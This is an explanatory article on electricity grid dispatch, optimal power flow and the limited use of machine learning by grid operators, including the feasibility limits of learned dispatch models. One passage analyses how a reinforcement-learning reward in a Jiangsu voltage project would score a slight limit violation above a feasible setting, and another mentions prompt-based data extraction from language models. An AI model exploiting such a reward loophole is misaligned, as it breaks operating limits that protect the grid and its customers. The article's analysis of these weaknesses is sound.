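# AI in Electricity Grid Dispatch: Instability, Outdated Network Data and Independent Checks

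## How a power grid is dispatched

Dispatch is the process of deciding, every few minutes, how much power each generator on an electricity grid should produce. In much of North America, an independent system operator (ISO) makes this decision. The ISO runs the grid and its wholesale market but owns none of the lines. Its staff use a series of computer programs that estimate the grid's current condition, test what would happen if a piece of equipment failed, and search for the cheapest set of generator outputs that stays within all limits. Researchers have trained machine-learning models to predict the result of that search directly, in a small fraction of the time.

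The speed is useful only if the grid can carry the predicted dispatch. A grid that exceeds its operating limits can fail over a very wide area. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that 50 million people were in the region that lost power that day. Judging a predicted dispatch therefore takes some knowledge of the physics it must obey and of the programs that already calculate dispatch.

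### Balance, limits and voltage

The wires of a grid store practically no energy, so generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. Batteries now move some energy from one part of the day to another, but at any instant a battery acts as a generator or a load. If generation exceeds demand, the surplus speeds up the spinning generators, and the frequency of the alternating current rises above its nominal value, which is 60 hertz in North America. If generation falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Small variations happen all the time. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, large ones cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades, and at very low frequencies relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, a step called load shedding. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere in an interconnected grid,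 so it shows whether total generation matches total demand, but not whether the power comes from the right places.

Location matters because every line has a limit. Current heats the conductor, the metal expands, and an overhead line sags towards the objects below it. If it comes too close to a tree, the current arcs across the gap and the line short-circuits. Most lines have a normal rating and a higher one for emergencies. Other limits protect stability. A region may import so much power over one corridor that losing a line there would make voltages collapse or throw generators out of step with one another, sometimes within a few sixtieths of a second. Engineers express these stability limits, like the thermal ones, as a maximum flow. They have no affordable device for holding a line to its maximum, so the main way to lower the flow is to turn some generators down and others up.

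To maintain voltage, an alternating-current grid needs reactive power as well as the real power, measured in watts, that runs equipment. Reactive power sustains the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and the lines themselves. Voltage sags where reactive power is short and rises where there is too much. Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power and lightly loaded ones produce it, and under heavy load it travels only short distances. A city can therefore receive all the megawatts it needs over long lines and still lose voltage because no generator or capacitor nearby supplies the reactive power.

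### Why power does not follow the contract

A contract for electricity names a seller and a buyer but does not affect the route the power takes between them. Power flows over every path that connects them, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance, which combines resistance and reactance. On high-voltage lines, reactance is much larger than resistance.

A network of three buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet, is enough to show the consequences. Lines of equal reactance connect each pair of buses. The only load, 300 MW, is at bus 3. Generator 1, at bus 1, costs $20 per megawatt-hour, and generator 2, at bus 2, costs $40. Line 1–3 can carry up to 180 MW, and the other two lines have spare capacity.

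Suppose the customers at bus 3 sign a contract for the whole 300 MW with generator 1. The direct route, line 1–3, has half the reactance of the detour through bus 2, so it carries twice as much: 200 MW go directly and 100 MW go round by bus 2. The same holds for generator 2, which sends two thirds of its output straight down line 2–3 and one third round through bus 1. If P₁ and P₂ stand for the two outputs in megawatts, the flow on line 1–3 is

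(2/3) P₁ + (1/3) P₂ = 100 + P₁/3,

where the right-hand side uses the fact that P₁ and P₂ add up to 300. Even with generator 1 switched off, line 1–3 carries 100 MW that belong, on paper, to a sale between bus 2 and bus 3. Each megawatt that the operator moves from generator 1 to generator 2 relieves the line by only a third of a megawatt. Engineers call that third a sensitivity, and dispatch programs hold a table of such numbers for every generator and every line that is close to its limit.

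### From measurements to instructions

The operator has to know the state of the network before any program can compute a dispatch. Meters and switches in the substations send readings to the control room every few seconds. A topology processor uses the switch positions to work out which lines, transformers and bus sections are connected to one another at that moment. Every later program uses this result, called the topology, including any errors in it.

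The state estimator runs next, usually every few minutes. Meters drift, some readings arrive late or not at all, and the rest contradict each other slightly. The estimator computes the set of bus voltages that best fits all the readings, usually by minimising the weighted sum of squared differences between the measured values and those implied by the network equations. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT, 2006), which operates most of that state's grid, specified for the market it was then building that the topology and state estimators would produce the data used by both the security analysis and the dispatch program. Two programs that appear to be separate therefore depend on the same data about the grid.

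Contingency analysis then uses the estimated state to predict the effects of a failure. The program removes one element, such as a line, from the model and runs a power flow, which calculates the voltages and line flows that result from a given dispatch and network. The power flow does not optimise the dispatch. It treats the output of nearly all the generators as fixed, uses one, the slack generator, to make up any remaining difference, and solves for the rest. The program compares the result with the emergency limits, restores the element and repeats the process with the next one. Li and Hedman (2019) report in *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy* that New England's operator runs this analysis every six minutes and that California's simulates about 2,200 contingencies every five minutes. The New England software sends operators any constraint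 on which the flow after a failure would exceed 90% of the emergency limit.

Checking for voltage collapse and loss of synchronism requires heavier calculations, and ERCOT has separate tools for them. Under ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 1158* (2024), if an operator finds that one of these tools has not run in the last 15 to 20 minutes, the operator reruns the network programs, keeps watching the line flows and notifies a support engineer. If the state estimator or the contingency analysis becomes unavailable, ERCOT issues an advisory to the companies that operate the transmission lines. The grid keeps running through such an outage, but the operators no longer know how close it is to its limits.

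Economic dispatch turns this information into instructions. At PJM, the system operator for the mid-Atlantic states and part of the Midwest, the program runs automatically every five minutes, or whenever an operator starts it, and solves several cases. Its inputs, listed in PJM's market rules (PJM, 2016), are the state estimator's output, the load forecast, the generators' offers, the table of sensitivities, planned outages, and the power that PJM has agreed to exchange with its neighbours. The program needs the load forecast because generators take time to change their output, so a dispatch computed now has to suit demand a few minutes ahead.

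Demand changes between runs of the dispatch program. Within seconds of a disturbance, generators respond automatically. Texas RE, which monitors reliability in Texas, defines this primary frequency response as an immediate change in output, proportional to the deviation in frequency and in the direction that stabilises it. Automatic generation control then adjusts selected generators every few seconds to bring frequency and exchanges with neighbouring areas back to schedule. Its input is the area control error, which measures how far an area's generation is from what it should be. The proposed North American standard *Balancing Authority Control* requires operators to collect the data for it at least every six seconds. After the sudden loss of a large generator, the error has to recover within 15 minutes. By then the dispatch program has run two or three more times and can shift generation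 to cheaper plants.

People oversee the whole sequence. ERCOT's procedure manual (2025) assigns an operator to a real-time desk to monitor the dispatch program, keep frequency within tolerance, and respond when the weather or load forecast is wrong. On an ordinary day, though, the optimisation calculates each generator's output, so operators don't have to work it out by hand.

### Optimal power flow

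The optimisation in economic dispatch belongs to a family of problems called optimal power flow (OPF). *Collection of Power Flow models* (Tang and Ferris, 2015) describes the general form as minimising cost subject to equations that balance power at each bus and inequalities that limit generation and flow. The French engineer Jacques Carpentier first formulated OPF in 1962. *History of Optimal Power Flow and Formulations* (Cain, O'Neill and Castillo, 2012) notes that grid operators solve some form of it yearly for planning, daily for the day-ahead market, hourly, and even every five minutes.

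AC-OPF is the version with the full physics of alternating current. Its unknowns are the real and reactive output of every generator and, at every bus, the size of the voltage and its angle. The angle describes timing: voltages at different buses peak at slightly different moments, and real power flows mainly from buses that peak earlier to buses that peak later. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, a benchmark for machine-learning methods, write the objective as the sum over all generators of

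c₂P² + c₁P + c₀,

where P is a generator's output and the three coefficients describe its costs. The dispatch has to satisfy two equations at each bus i. Let Pᵢ be the real power that enters the network there, generation minus demand, and Qᵢ the reactive power. Then

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ).

V is the voltage at a bus, and θᵢⱼ is the difference in angle between buses i and j. G and B describe how readily the network conducts between them, with G reflecting its resistance and B mostly its reactance. Each generator's real and reactive output, each voltage and the angle across each line must stay within upper and lower limits, and each line has a maximum for its combined real and reactive flow. A dispatch is feasible if it meets all of these conditions.

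The sines, cosines and products of voltages make the problem hard. The set of feasible dispatches is not convex, so a point halfway between two feasible dispatches can be infeasible. A solver that improves its answer step by step can stop at a solution that is better only than those near it, or fail to find one at all. AC-OPF is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Around 2012, staff of FERC, the US federal energy regulator, wrote in the series *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers* that fifty years of work had produced no fast and robust technique, and that a good one could save tens of billions of dollars a year. In their tests, several commercial solvers failed to converge from some starting points. Adding tight limits on line current to standard networks of 14 to 118 buses made the solution take 2 to 20 times as long. Computers have improved a great deal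 since then, but Liu and colleagues still report that operators often use a simpler model instead because AC-OPF is slow on large networks.

That model is DC-OPF, which despite its name describes an alternating-current grid. It rests on three assumptions: all voltages sit exactly at their nominal value, angle differences are small, and lines have no resistance worth counting. Setting V to 1 and G to 0 in the first equation above, and replacing the sine of a small angle with the angle itself, leaves

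Pᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ).

The flow on a line becomes Bᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ), and the line's limit applies to that value. Everything is now linear, so a computer can solve the problem reliably even for a very large grid. Engineers normally formulate the real-time programs this way. Van Horn, Sauer and Domínguez-García, at the University of Illinois, describe security-constrained economic dispatch as a convex problem, typically with a linearised power flow and a cost curve that is either quadratic or made of straight segments.

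The linear model, DC-OPF, leaves out the second equation, so it has no reactive power or voltage limits. It also leaves out losses, so operators add an estimate of them. A dispatch that satisfies every DC-OPF constraint can still, on the real grid, pull the voltage at some bus below its minimum or load a line with reactive flow that the model omits. This is partly why operators run AC power flows and voltage studies alongside the dispatch. Some methods compromise between the linear and full AC models by repeatedly linearising the AC equations around the latest solution. In one of FERC's tests, such a method came within 2.5% of the best known AC solution, compared with 18% for the same linear model without the repeated corrections, and solution times were up to about eight times shorter than those of a nonlinear solver.

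For the three-bus network, DC-OPF is small enough to solve by hand. With equal values of B on all lines, its equations give the flow on line 1–3 as (2P₁ + P₂)/3, the same 100 + P₁/3 as before. The problem is to minimise 20P₁ + 40P₂ subject to

P₁ + P₂ = 300 and 100 + P₁/3 ≤ 180,

with neither output below zero. Without the line limit, generator 1 would supply everything for $6,000 an hour, and line 1–3 would carry 200 MW. The limit caps generator 1 at 240 MW. Generator 2 supplies the other 60 MW, and the cost rises to $7,200. Removing an overload of 20 MW took a shift of 60 MW, because of the sensitivity of one third.

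By the same arithmetic, the marginal price at bus 3 is higher than the cost of either generator. If demand there rises by 1 MW, generator 1 cannot meet it alone because the line is full, and neither can generator 2, because a third of its extra output would also flow over that line. The cheapest solution is to raise generator 2's output by 2 MW and lower generator 1's by 1 MW, at a net cost of $60. In a wholesale market with prices for each location, customers at bus 3 would pay that price.

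### N-1 security and its price

The 240/60 dispatch stays within every limit as long as all three lines are in service. If line 1–2 fails, all 240 MW from generator 1 flows through line 1–3, a third more than the line can carry. If protective relays then disconnect line 1–3 as well, generator 1 is cut off from the grid, leaving only 60 MW from generator 2 to meet a demand of 300 MW. Frequency drops sharply, and relays shed most of the load. Line 1–2 carried only 60 MW before it failed, so its loading alone would not have shown that losing it was dangerous.

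Grid operators guard against this with N-1 security, the requirement that the grid stay within limits after the loss of any single element. N is the number of elements in service. Operators must meet this requirement before anything fails, because overloads and instabilities can spread faster than people can react. A dispatch has to withstand the most severe single loss, however unlikely. In some places, such as dense cities or corridors where two lines share the same towers, operators prepare for the simultaneous loss of two elements.

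In the example, the dispatch must meet one more constraint to survive the loss of line 1–2. Generator 1's entire output has to fit on line 1–3, so P₁ can be at most 180 MW. The optimum moves to 180/120 MW, at a cost of $8,400 an hour.

| Dispatch, generator 1 / generator 2 | Cost per hour | Flow on line 1–3 | Flow on line 1–3 after losing line 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 / 0 MW (ignores the line limit) | $6,000 | 200 MW | 300 MW |
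| 240 / 60 MW (respects the limit with all lines in service) | $7,200 | 180 MW | 240 MW |
| 180 / 120 MW (also survives the loss of line 1–2) | $8,400 | 160 MW | 180 MW |

Customers pay the extra $1,200 an hour for security against that one failure, even in hours when the line does not fail. In normal operation, line 1–3 appears to have 20 MW to spare while an expensive generator runs in place of a cheap one, so anyone who compared only present flows with present limits would conclude that the operator was wasting money. The extra cost also depends on line 1–3's emergency rating. If it could carry 200 MW for a short time after a failure, generator 1 could run at 200 MW and the secure dispatch would cost $8,000.

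This small network cannot achieve full N-1 security. Losing line 2–3 would leave line 1–3 as the only path to the load, and it would have to carry all 300 MW however the two generators split the output. The operator would have to disconnect 120 MW of customers or build a stronger line. Losing generator 2 would be a milder problem, since generator 1 alone would load line 1–3 to 200 MW. The example shows only that the 180/120 dispatch is secure against the loss of line 1–2.

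On a real grid, the number of constraints is itself a problem. A program that checked 2,200 contingencies against, say, 10,000 lines would have to enforce 22 million limits in each five-minute run. Most of these limits never come close to binding, so the dispatch program needs to include only the few that the contingency analysis finds do. This shortcut works as long as the new dispatch resembles the one the analysis examined. A dispatch that shifts power to a part of the network that doesn't usually carry it can run into limits that the program left out.

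After a failure, the grid has used up its margin, and the operators have to restore that margin. According to the Task Force, North American policy at the time of the 2003 blackout allowed them no more than 30 minutes to bring the system back within normal limits and make it able to withstand the next-worst loss. Operators first have to work out which loss that is, because it changes with every line that drops out. In the three-bus network with line 1–2 out, line 1–3 is exactly at its 180 MW limit, and each generator depends on a single line to reach the load.

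## What machine learning does in grid operation today

Grid operators use machine learning mainly to predict inputs to dispatch, such as demand. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a large operator letting a learned model set dispatch unchecked. The closest documented case is in China's Jiangsu province, where a learned model calculated voltage settings for generators but not how many megawatts they should produce.

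The uses of machine learning in grid operation can be ranked by how much authority they give a model, which depends on what stands between its output and the equipment. At the highest level, closed-loop use, the output takes effect without a person's approval.

| Use | What the model supplies | What comes between the model and the grid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | An input, such as expected demand | The dispatch program and its limits | Battery forecasts at ERCOT, in service |
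| Advice | A suggested action | A person | A planning tool for the Dutch operator TenneT, in development in 2024 |
| Speeding up a solver | A shortcut, such as a starting point | The conventional solver | A possible use at ERCOT in 2025 |
| Replacing the solver | The answer itself | Whatever check the operator adds | Voltage settings in Jiangsu, from 2019 |
| Closed-loop control | A command | At most an automatic check | A small voltage pilot in Jiangsu, under way in 2020 |

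### Forecasting

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in service. One predicts how much energy the batteries on the Texas grid hold, both in total and individually. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can vary their demand. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and both update every hour. Seven models, most built from decision trees, each make a prediction, and the tool averages the results. A separate neural network adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. Staff see the forecasts on an internal website, where they look for problems in the market. ERCOT does not describe a direct feed from these tools into the dispatch program.

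Even on this lowest rung, a forecast error can leave the grid insecure. In the three-bus network, the 180/120 MW dispatch is secure against the loss of line 1–2 at the forecast demand of 300 MW. If demand turns out to be 310 MW and generator 1 automatically covers the difference, line 1–3 carries about 167 MW, well below its limit of 180 MW. But if line 1–2 then failed, line 1–3 would have to carry generator 1's full 190 MW. This could happen even though the dispatch program had correctly enforced every limit for the forecast demand.

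Forecasting models also need people to maintain them. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) describe a model that a team of volunteers at PJM built to forecast net interchange, the power PJM exchanges with its neighbours. The model performed very well on some connections, and PJM planned to put it into service. But the volunteers had other jobs, nobody was free to maintain the model, and PJM ended the project. Models need maintenance because demand drifts away from the data they were trained on. From March to May 2020, during the pandemic restrictions, PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4%. Walter and colleagues note that accuracy can decline gradually, which makes it hard to tell when to retrain a model or switch to a backup.

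Forecasting was still one of the main uses of AI in grid operation in 2026. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit limit wider use.

### Advice to operators

PJM has tested a method for choosing which customers to cut off, one of the most serious decisions an operator makes. In 2022 a derecho, a long-lived windstorm, left the utility American Electric Power with 16 transmission outages. PJM told the utility to shed load before anything else failed, because the next failure could have set off a cascade. PJM's tools were designed for one contingency and one overloaded element at a time, but PJM faced ten contingencies and several constraints at once. A later research paper proposed an optimisation to calculate how much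 load to shed for all the constraints together, and a clustering algorithm to suggest alternative groups of local feeders to disconnect. The tests succeeded, but PJM staff concluded in an internal discussion that an operator would still have to verify any such plan before PJM sent it out.

Other PJM projects ended for more ordinary reasons. One tool showed anomalies in demand as a storm crossed an area, but operators could not act on the information. Another was designed to identify which of the outage tickets that transmission companies file announced new equipment going into service. Staff do this by hand, which is slow and leads to errors. PJM kept the manual process because each company writes its tickets differently and the text needed too much preparation.

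ERCOT is developing a machine learning tool to look for errors in the data used by its conventional dispatch program. Its analysts found that most anomalies in market prices came from wrong inputs to that program. ERCOT now uses fixed rules to catch these errors, but some could go unnoticed for more than six months. The tool checks the inputs and the resulting prices with statistical tests and several machine learning models. ERCOT lists anomaly detection among its deployed uses but describes this tool as still in development.

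In Europe, much of the work on advising operators concerns topology, meaning how the grid's lines are connected. Opening or closing switches in a substation can move power off an overloaded line without changing any generator's output, but there are far too many combinations for a person to try. According to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the French transmission operator RTE launched a competition on this problem in 2019, called Learning to Run a Power Network. Researchers were invited to apply reinforcement learning, in which a model, called an agent, tries actions and learns from a score for each result. Artelys, a software company that competed, describes the competition's grid in its *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) as synthetic but representative, with a decision every five minutes. The agents ran this simulated grid by themselves, but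 the tool Artelys was developing for TenneT's real control room only computes plans of switch positions a day ahead for operators to consider.

### Language-model assistants

PJM loaded its public manuals, tariff and operating agreement into Microsoft's Copilot Studio and gave a group of staff a language-model chatbot that answered questions about them. After several months, PJM judged that the chatbot was imperfect but could save staff a lot of time. The chatbot used public texts, not live measurements, so an error could affect the grid only if someone acted on a rule it had misstated. PJM also holds confidential data that could endanger the grid if it leaked. It has reason to be careful about giving such data to generative models, because Walter and colleagues warn that an attacker can extract data from them with cleverly written prompts.

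ERCOT has considered a larger role for language models. Its list of possible uses includes having a model sift through measurements from across the grid, point out problems and recommend emergency actions, including load shedding. The operator would still decide, and the same paper gives strong reasons for that. Language models were trained on little specialised power-engineering data, lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles. ERCOT concludes that they can support experts but are not reliable enough for critical applications. Neither PJM's pilot nor any use on ERCOT's list gives a language model control of a generator or a switch.

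### Speeding up the solver

In a table of ideas it calls preliminary, ERCOT lists a possible use of machine learning closer to dispatch, in security-constrained optimal power flow, which accounts for contingencies. This calculation is so slow that ERCOT has to limit what it studies in real time. Machine learning might speed it up, for example by predicting which few limits will bind, while the conventional solver still computes the answer.

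ERCOT faces several obstacles to using machine learning. Its operating data is often incomplete, inconsistent and scattered among departments, and few of its staff have training in machine learning. North American rules for protecting critical infrastructure restrict ERCOT's use of cloud computing. Engineers also hesitate to trust a recommendation when they cannot see how the model reached it.

### Voltage control in Jiangsu

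The Jiangsu project went further and replaced the solver. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes software installed in the provincial grid company's control centre in November 2019. Every five minutes, the software received a snapshot of the grid around the city of Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators at five power plants. A reinforcement-learning agent then calculated a voltage setting for each plant in less than 20 milliseconds. The aim was to reduce the energy lost in the lines while keeping every voltage between 97% and 107% of its nominal value and every line within its rating. This is the AC-OPF problem with losses minimised instead of cost.

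The agent learned from snapshots of the real grid. It proposed settings, the operators' own AC power flow program computed the resulting voltages and flows, and a formula turned these into a score. If every limit held and losses fell, the score was

50 − 1000 ΔP,

where ΔP is the change in losses as a fraction, negative when losses fall. A cut of 3% therefore scored 80. If losses rose by 2% or more, the score was −100. If any voltage or line flow was outside its limits, the score was minus a weighted sum of the excesses.

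The score therefore discourages violations but does not rule them out. Under the formula as printed, settings that leave one voltage slightly too high score close to zero, while settings that satisfy every limit but raise losses by 2% score −100. Given only those two options, an agent that maximised its score would choose the violation. Training can still produce an agent that rarely breaks a limit.

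As further safeguards, the team ran several training processes side by side, updated them twice a week and used whichever agent performed best. It also limited the voltage settings to a fixed range, but the paper's example, 90% to 110% of nominal, is wider than the range of permitted voltages. During training, the team tested every action with a power flow calculation, but Diao and colleagues describe no separate test of the settings that the finished agent produced in the control centre.

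Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The agent gave valid settings for all but about 43 of them (99.41%). Losses fell by 3.64% on average. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was outside its limits before the agent acted. The agent corrected the problem completely in 1,014 and reduced it in the other five.

These are good results, but they cover six weeks of one winter in one city. To test the trained agent, the team made extra copies of the data, shuffled them and set aside 20%, so many test snapshots probably had duplicates in the training data. The savings also appear to be calculated, since Diao and colleagues describe their evidence as numerical simulations in the real-time environment. They mention closed-loop use only as a separate pilot, then under way, in which an agent's commands would switch capacitors and reactors to regulate voltage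 in a small zone. The paper contains no results from that pilot.

Chinese operators accepted closed-loop voltage control itself. *A Practical Two-Level Automatic Voltage Control System* describes a system that ran in closed loop on three provincial grids and used conventional optimisation to choose its commands. Its designers made sure it would keep working if the control centre's state estimator failed.

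In New England, comparable work has stayed in simulation. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent on the regional operator's own network model. The team, which included staff of the operator, reduced the model from about 21,000 buses to 1,200 and trained the agent on 20 selected outages of one or two elements. They then tested it on ten new outages in 5,000 cases, and the agent corrected the voltages in a single step every time. Ten outages are few, however, compared with the roughly 2,200 in California's contingency analysis.

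In another of their tests, on a synthetic grid of 200 buses, the agent controlled 17 tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage in steps and wear with use. It moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 cases, a problem that counting corrected voltages would not reveal. The agent made fewer moves after the researchers added a reward for leaving equipment alone. Shi and colleagues call the practical deployment of such agents "nascent".

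### Planning and grid-connection studies

The Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up science and engineering with AI, also aims to make grid calculations faster, though its best-documented grid projects concern planning rather than dispatch. POWER Magazine's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* reports that the programme began with an executive order in November 2025 and that one of its targets is to make grid connection decisions up to 100 times faster. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) puts the first round of awards, in July 2026, at nearly 300 across all fields, while FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* gives 278 and notes that most went to small teams in a first phase. The total had reached 297 by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy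 Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, lists grid management, faster connection studies and real-time support for operators among the aims of the grid projects.

One of the larger grid projects is a planning tool. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* (2026) describes a three-year effort to build a foundation model, a large model that can serve many tasks, to simulate adding new loads to the grid. The goal is to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* names New York's grid operator and several utilities among the partners. Arizona State University leads another Genesis Mission project. T&D World's *DOE Selects ASU to Lead Genesis Mission Project for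 Grid Resilience Initiative* also describes that project as a planning tool, meant to assess thousands of scenarios of demand, new technology and extreme weather.

Brookhaven already has a related system, GridSearch, which screens thousands of places where a data centre or another large load might connect. Hendrik Hamann, who leads the laboratory's work on it, said in R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* that its models learn the grid's behaviour directly instead of solving each scenario with physics equations. He claimed speedups of up to 1,000 times and studies that take minutes instead of months, but the article gives no error rates. Replacing the solver here is technically the same step as replacing it in dispatch, but the risk is much smaller because engineers can recheck a promising site with a conventional solver before anyone builds a line to it. They have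 months to catch an error that would reach the generators within minutes in real-time dispatch.

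## Learned dispatch models and why accuracy is not feasibility

A learned dispatch model is a fast imitation of a conventional solver. To build one, engineers generate thousands of demand patterns, usually by varying every load at random around its normal value, and use a solver to find the cheapest dispatch for each. They then adjust the numbers inside the model until its output for each pattern comes close to the solver's. The trained model computes a dispatch for a new pattern in a single pass of arithmetic, without searching. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a small neural network took about half a millisecond to produce a DC-OPF dispatch for a 300-bus network, while the conventional solver took 3.3 seconds.

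A solver keeps adjusting its answer until every limit holds to within a small tolerance, and it reports a failure if it cannot meet them all. A learned model computes its answer in a single pass without this test, so it returns an answer for any input, whether or not that answer is feasible.

### How a small error breaks a limit

In the three-bus network, the cheapest dispatch with all lines in service is 240 MW from generator 1 and 60 MW from generator 2, which loads line 1–3 to exactly its 180 MW limit. Optimal dispatches often lie on a limit like this, because minimizing cost means using the cheaper generator until a limit prevents using more. Suppose a model predicts 246 MW for generator 1, an error of 2.5%, and generator 2 supplies the remaining 54 MW. Line 1–3 then carries 100 + 246/3 = 182 MW, which is 2 MW over its limit. An equal error in the other direction, 234 MW, puts 178 MW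 on the line, which is within the limit.

A model whose errors fall evenly on both sides of the right answer will therefore overload this line about half the time. Better accuracy makes the overloads smaller but no less frequent, unless the model also learns to err on the safe side.

Cost is an equally poor guide to feasibility. The 246/54 dispatch costs $7,080 an hour, $120 less than the optimum, because it uses more of the cheap generator than the line allows. The 234/66 dispatch costs $120 more than the optimum. A model that made each error half the time would have an average cost gap of zero.

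The best output for generator 1, the cheaper generator, can also change direction as demand grows. If demand at bus 3 is D, the flow on line 1–3 is (P₁ + D)/3. Generator 1 can supply all demand up to 270 MW. Above that, line 1–3 is full and generator 1's best output is 540 − D, so it falls by one megawatt for each extra megawatt of demand. A straight line fitted to demands spread evenly between 240 and 300 MW misses this bend. It predicts 255 MW at every demand, with an average error of only 7.5 MW, or 3%. At a demand of 300 MW, that prediction puts 185 MW on line 1–3, which is 5 MW over its limit.

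Large networks have many such bends. The optimal dispatch can change abruptly when a limit starts or stops binding, and the number of possible combinations of binding limits grows exponentially with the size of the system (Falconer and Mones, 2021, *Leveraging power grid topology in machine learning assisted optimal power flow*). Liu and colleagues found 3 combinations in their DC training data for a 30-bus network, 64 for a 118-bus network and 1,032 for a 300-bus network. Unlike a straight line, a neural network can fit these bends, but it needs training cases on both sides of each one.

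### Penalties in training

One remedy is to make violations costly during training. Plain regression minimises only the squared difference between the model's dispatch and the solver's. With a penalty, the training program minimises

squared error + w × violation,

where the violation is the amount by which the prediction exceeds its limits and w is a weight. Some designs raise w for any limit that the model keeps breaking. Others add the mathematical conditions that every optimum must satisfy, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. A third kind dispenses with solved cases and trains the model on generation cost and penalties alone.

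Like the score in the Jiangsu project, these methods discourage violations but do not rule them out. They can also reduce one kind of violation while increasing another. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the fixed penalty cut violations of the reactive power limits on the 118-bus AC problem by about a quarter compared with plain regression. However, voltage violations rose from close to zero, and the total barely changed.

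### Predicting some variables and solving for the rest

A model can predict some of the variables, and the rest can be calculated from them. In DC-OPF, it can predict the output of every generator except the slack generator, whose output is then set so that supply equals demand. In AC-OPF, it can predict the real output of every generator except the slack generator, along with the voltage at each generator bus. A power flow then computes the remaining voltages, the reactive power and the line flows. If the power flow converges, power balances at every bus.

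The prediction error then shows up in the quantities that the power flow computes. The slack generator may have to run above its maximum, or a line may exceed its limit. In the 246/54 dispatch, for example, generator 2 makes up the difference, so supply equals demand, but line 1–3 is still overloaded.

Designers can also force each predicted quantity into its own range. If x is the network's raw output, the prediction becomes

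l + σ(x)(u − l),

where l and u are the lower and upper limits and σ is a function that always lies between 0 and 1. This works for a limit on a single predicted quantity, such as one generator's output. It does nothing for a line limit, which depends on many quantities at once.

Some models instead predict the voltages and angles at all buses and calculate generation from them. Small errors in the angles can then become large errors in power. On a line with a reactance of 0.01 per unit, an error of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) in the angle difference changes the calculated flow by 1 per unit, which is 100 MW in the standard test networks.

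### Graph neural networks and CANOS

An ordinary neural network has one input for each load, in a fixed order, so it works for only one grid. A graph neural network follows the grid's structure, applying the same small functions at every bus and line, and neighbouring buses exchange numbers over many rounds. Removing a line removes one connection from the graph, and the rest of the computation still works. Falconer and Mones found that graph networks brought little benefit when the topology stayed fixed, because a generator's best output depends only weakly on the loads near it. When the topology varied from case to case, graph networks were more accurate than the other kinds of network.

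*CANOS* (Piloto, Liguori and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known graph model, which Google DeepMind trained for grids of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 buses. For each grid, the researchers solved 300,000 AC-OPF cases, varying each load by 20%, and another 300,000, half of which also lacked one generator, line or transformer. The model predicts bus voltages and generator outputs, uses the formula above to keep both within their ranges, and calculates the line flows from them. The training loss combined squared error with a penalty for constraint violations. The predicted dispatches cost within 1% of the solver's, and the model took 33 to 65 milliseconds to produce them.

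However, power did not quite balance at the buses. On the 10,000-bus grid, the mismatch in real power averaged a little over 2 MW per bus. Piloto and colleagues consider that tolerable for uses such as long-range planning, where engineers already accept DC-OPF, and suggest running a power flow for stricter uses. On the 500-bus grid with outages, a power flow started from the model's dispatch left the slack generator outside its limits by 15 MW on average, compared with 403 MW when the power flow started from a DC-OPF dispatch.

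That comparison is a serious argument for learned models, since operators use DC-OPF today. Their speed advantage is less certain. On the 10,000-bus grid, the power flow raised CANOS's total time from 54 milliseconds to about 19 seconds. The full AC solver took 870 seconds, but it ran on mixed cloud hardware with a free linear-algebra package, and Piloto and colleagues expect a better package to shorten that time.

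### Repairing a prediction

A repair step calculates a feasible dispatch from an infeasible prediction. The simplest method for DC-OPF, called projection, finds the feasible dispatch with the smallest squared distance from the prediction. In the three-bus network, it turns 246/54 MW into 240/60 MW, which happens to be the optimum. But projection does not guarantee the lowest cost. A prediction of 230/70 MW is already feasible, so projection does not change it, even though it costs $200 an hour more than the optimum.

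For AC-OPF, the feasible set is not convex and repair is harder. One approach runs a full AC-OPF solver whenever the prediction fails a check. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, combine the network and the solver more closely. Their network corrects the generator outputs of a DC-OPF solution, and an optimisation step then restores an AC solution. The size of the correction made in that step is the training signal, so the network learns to make predictions that need little repair. They claim that the design ensures feasibility.

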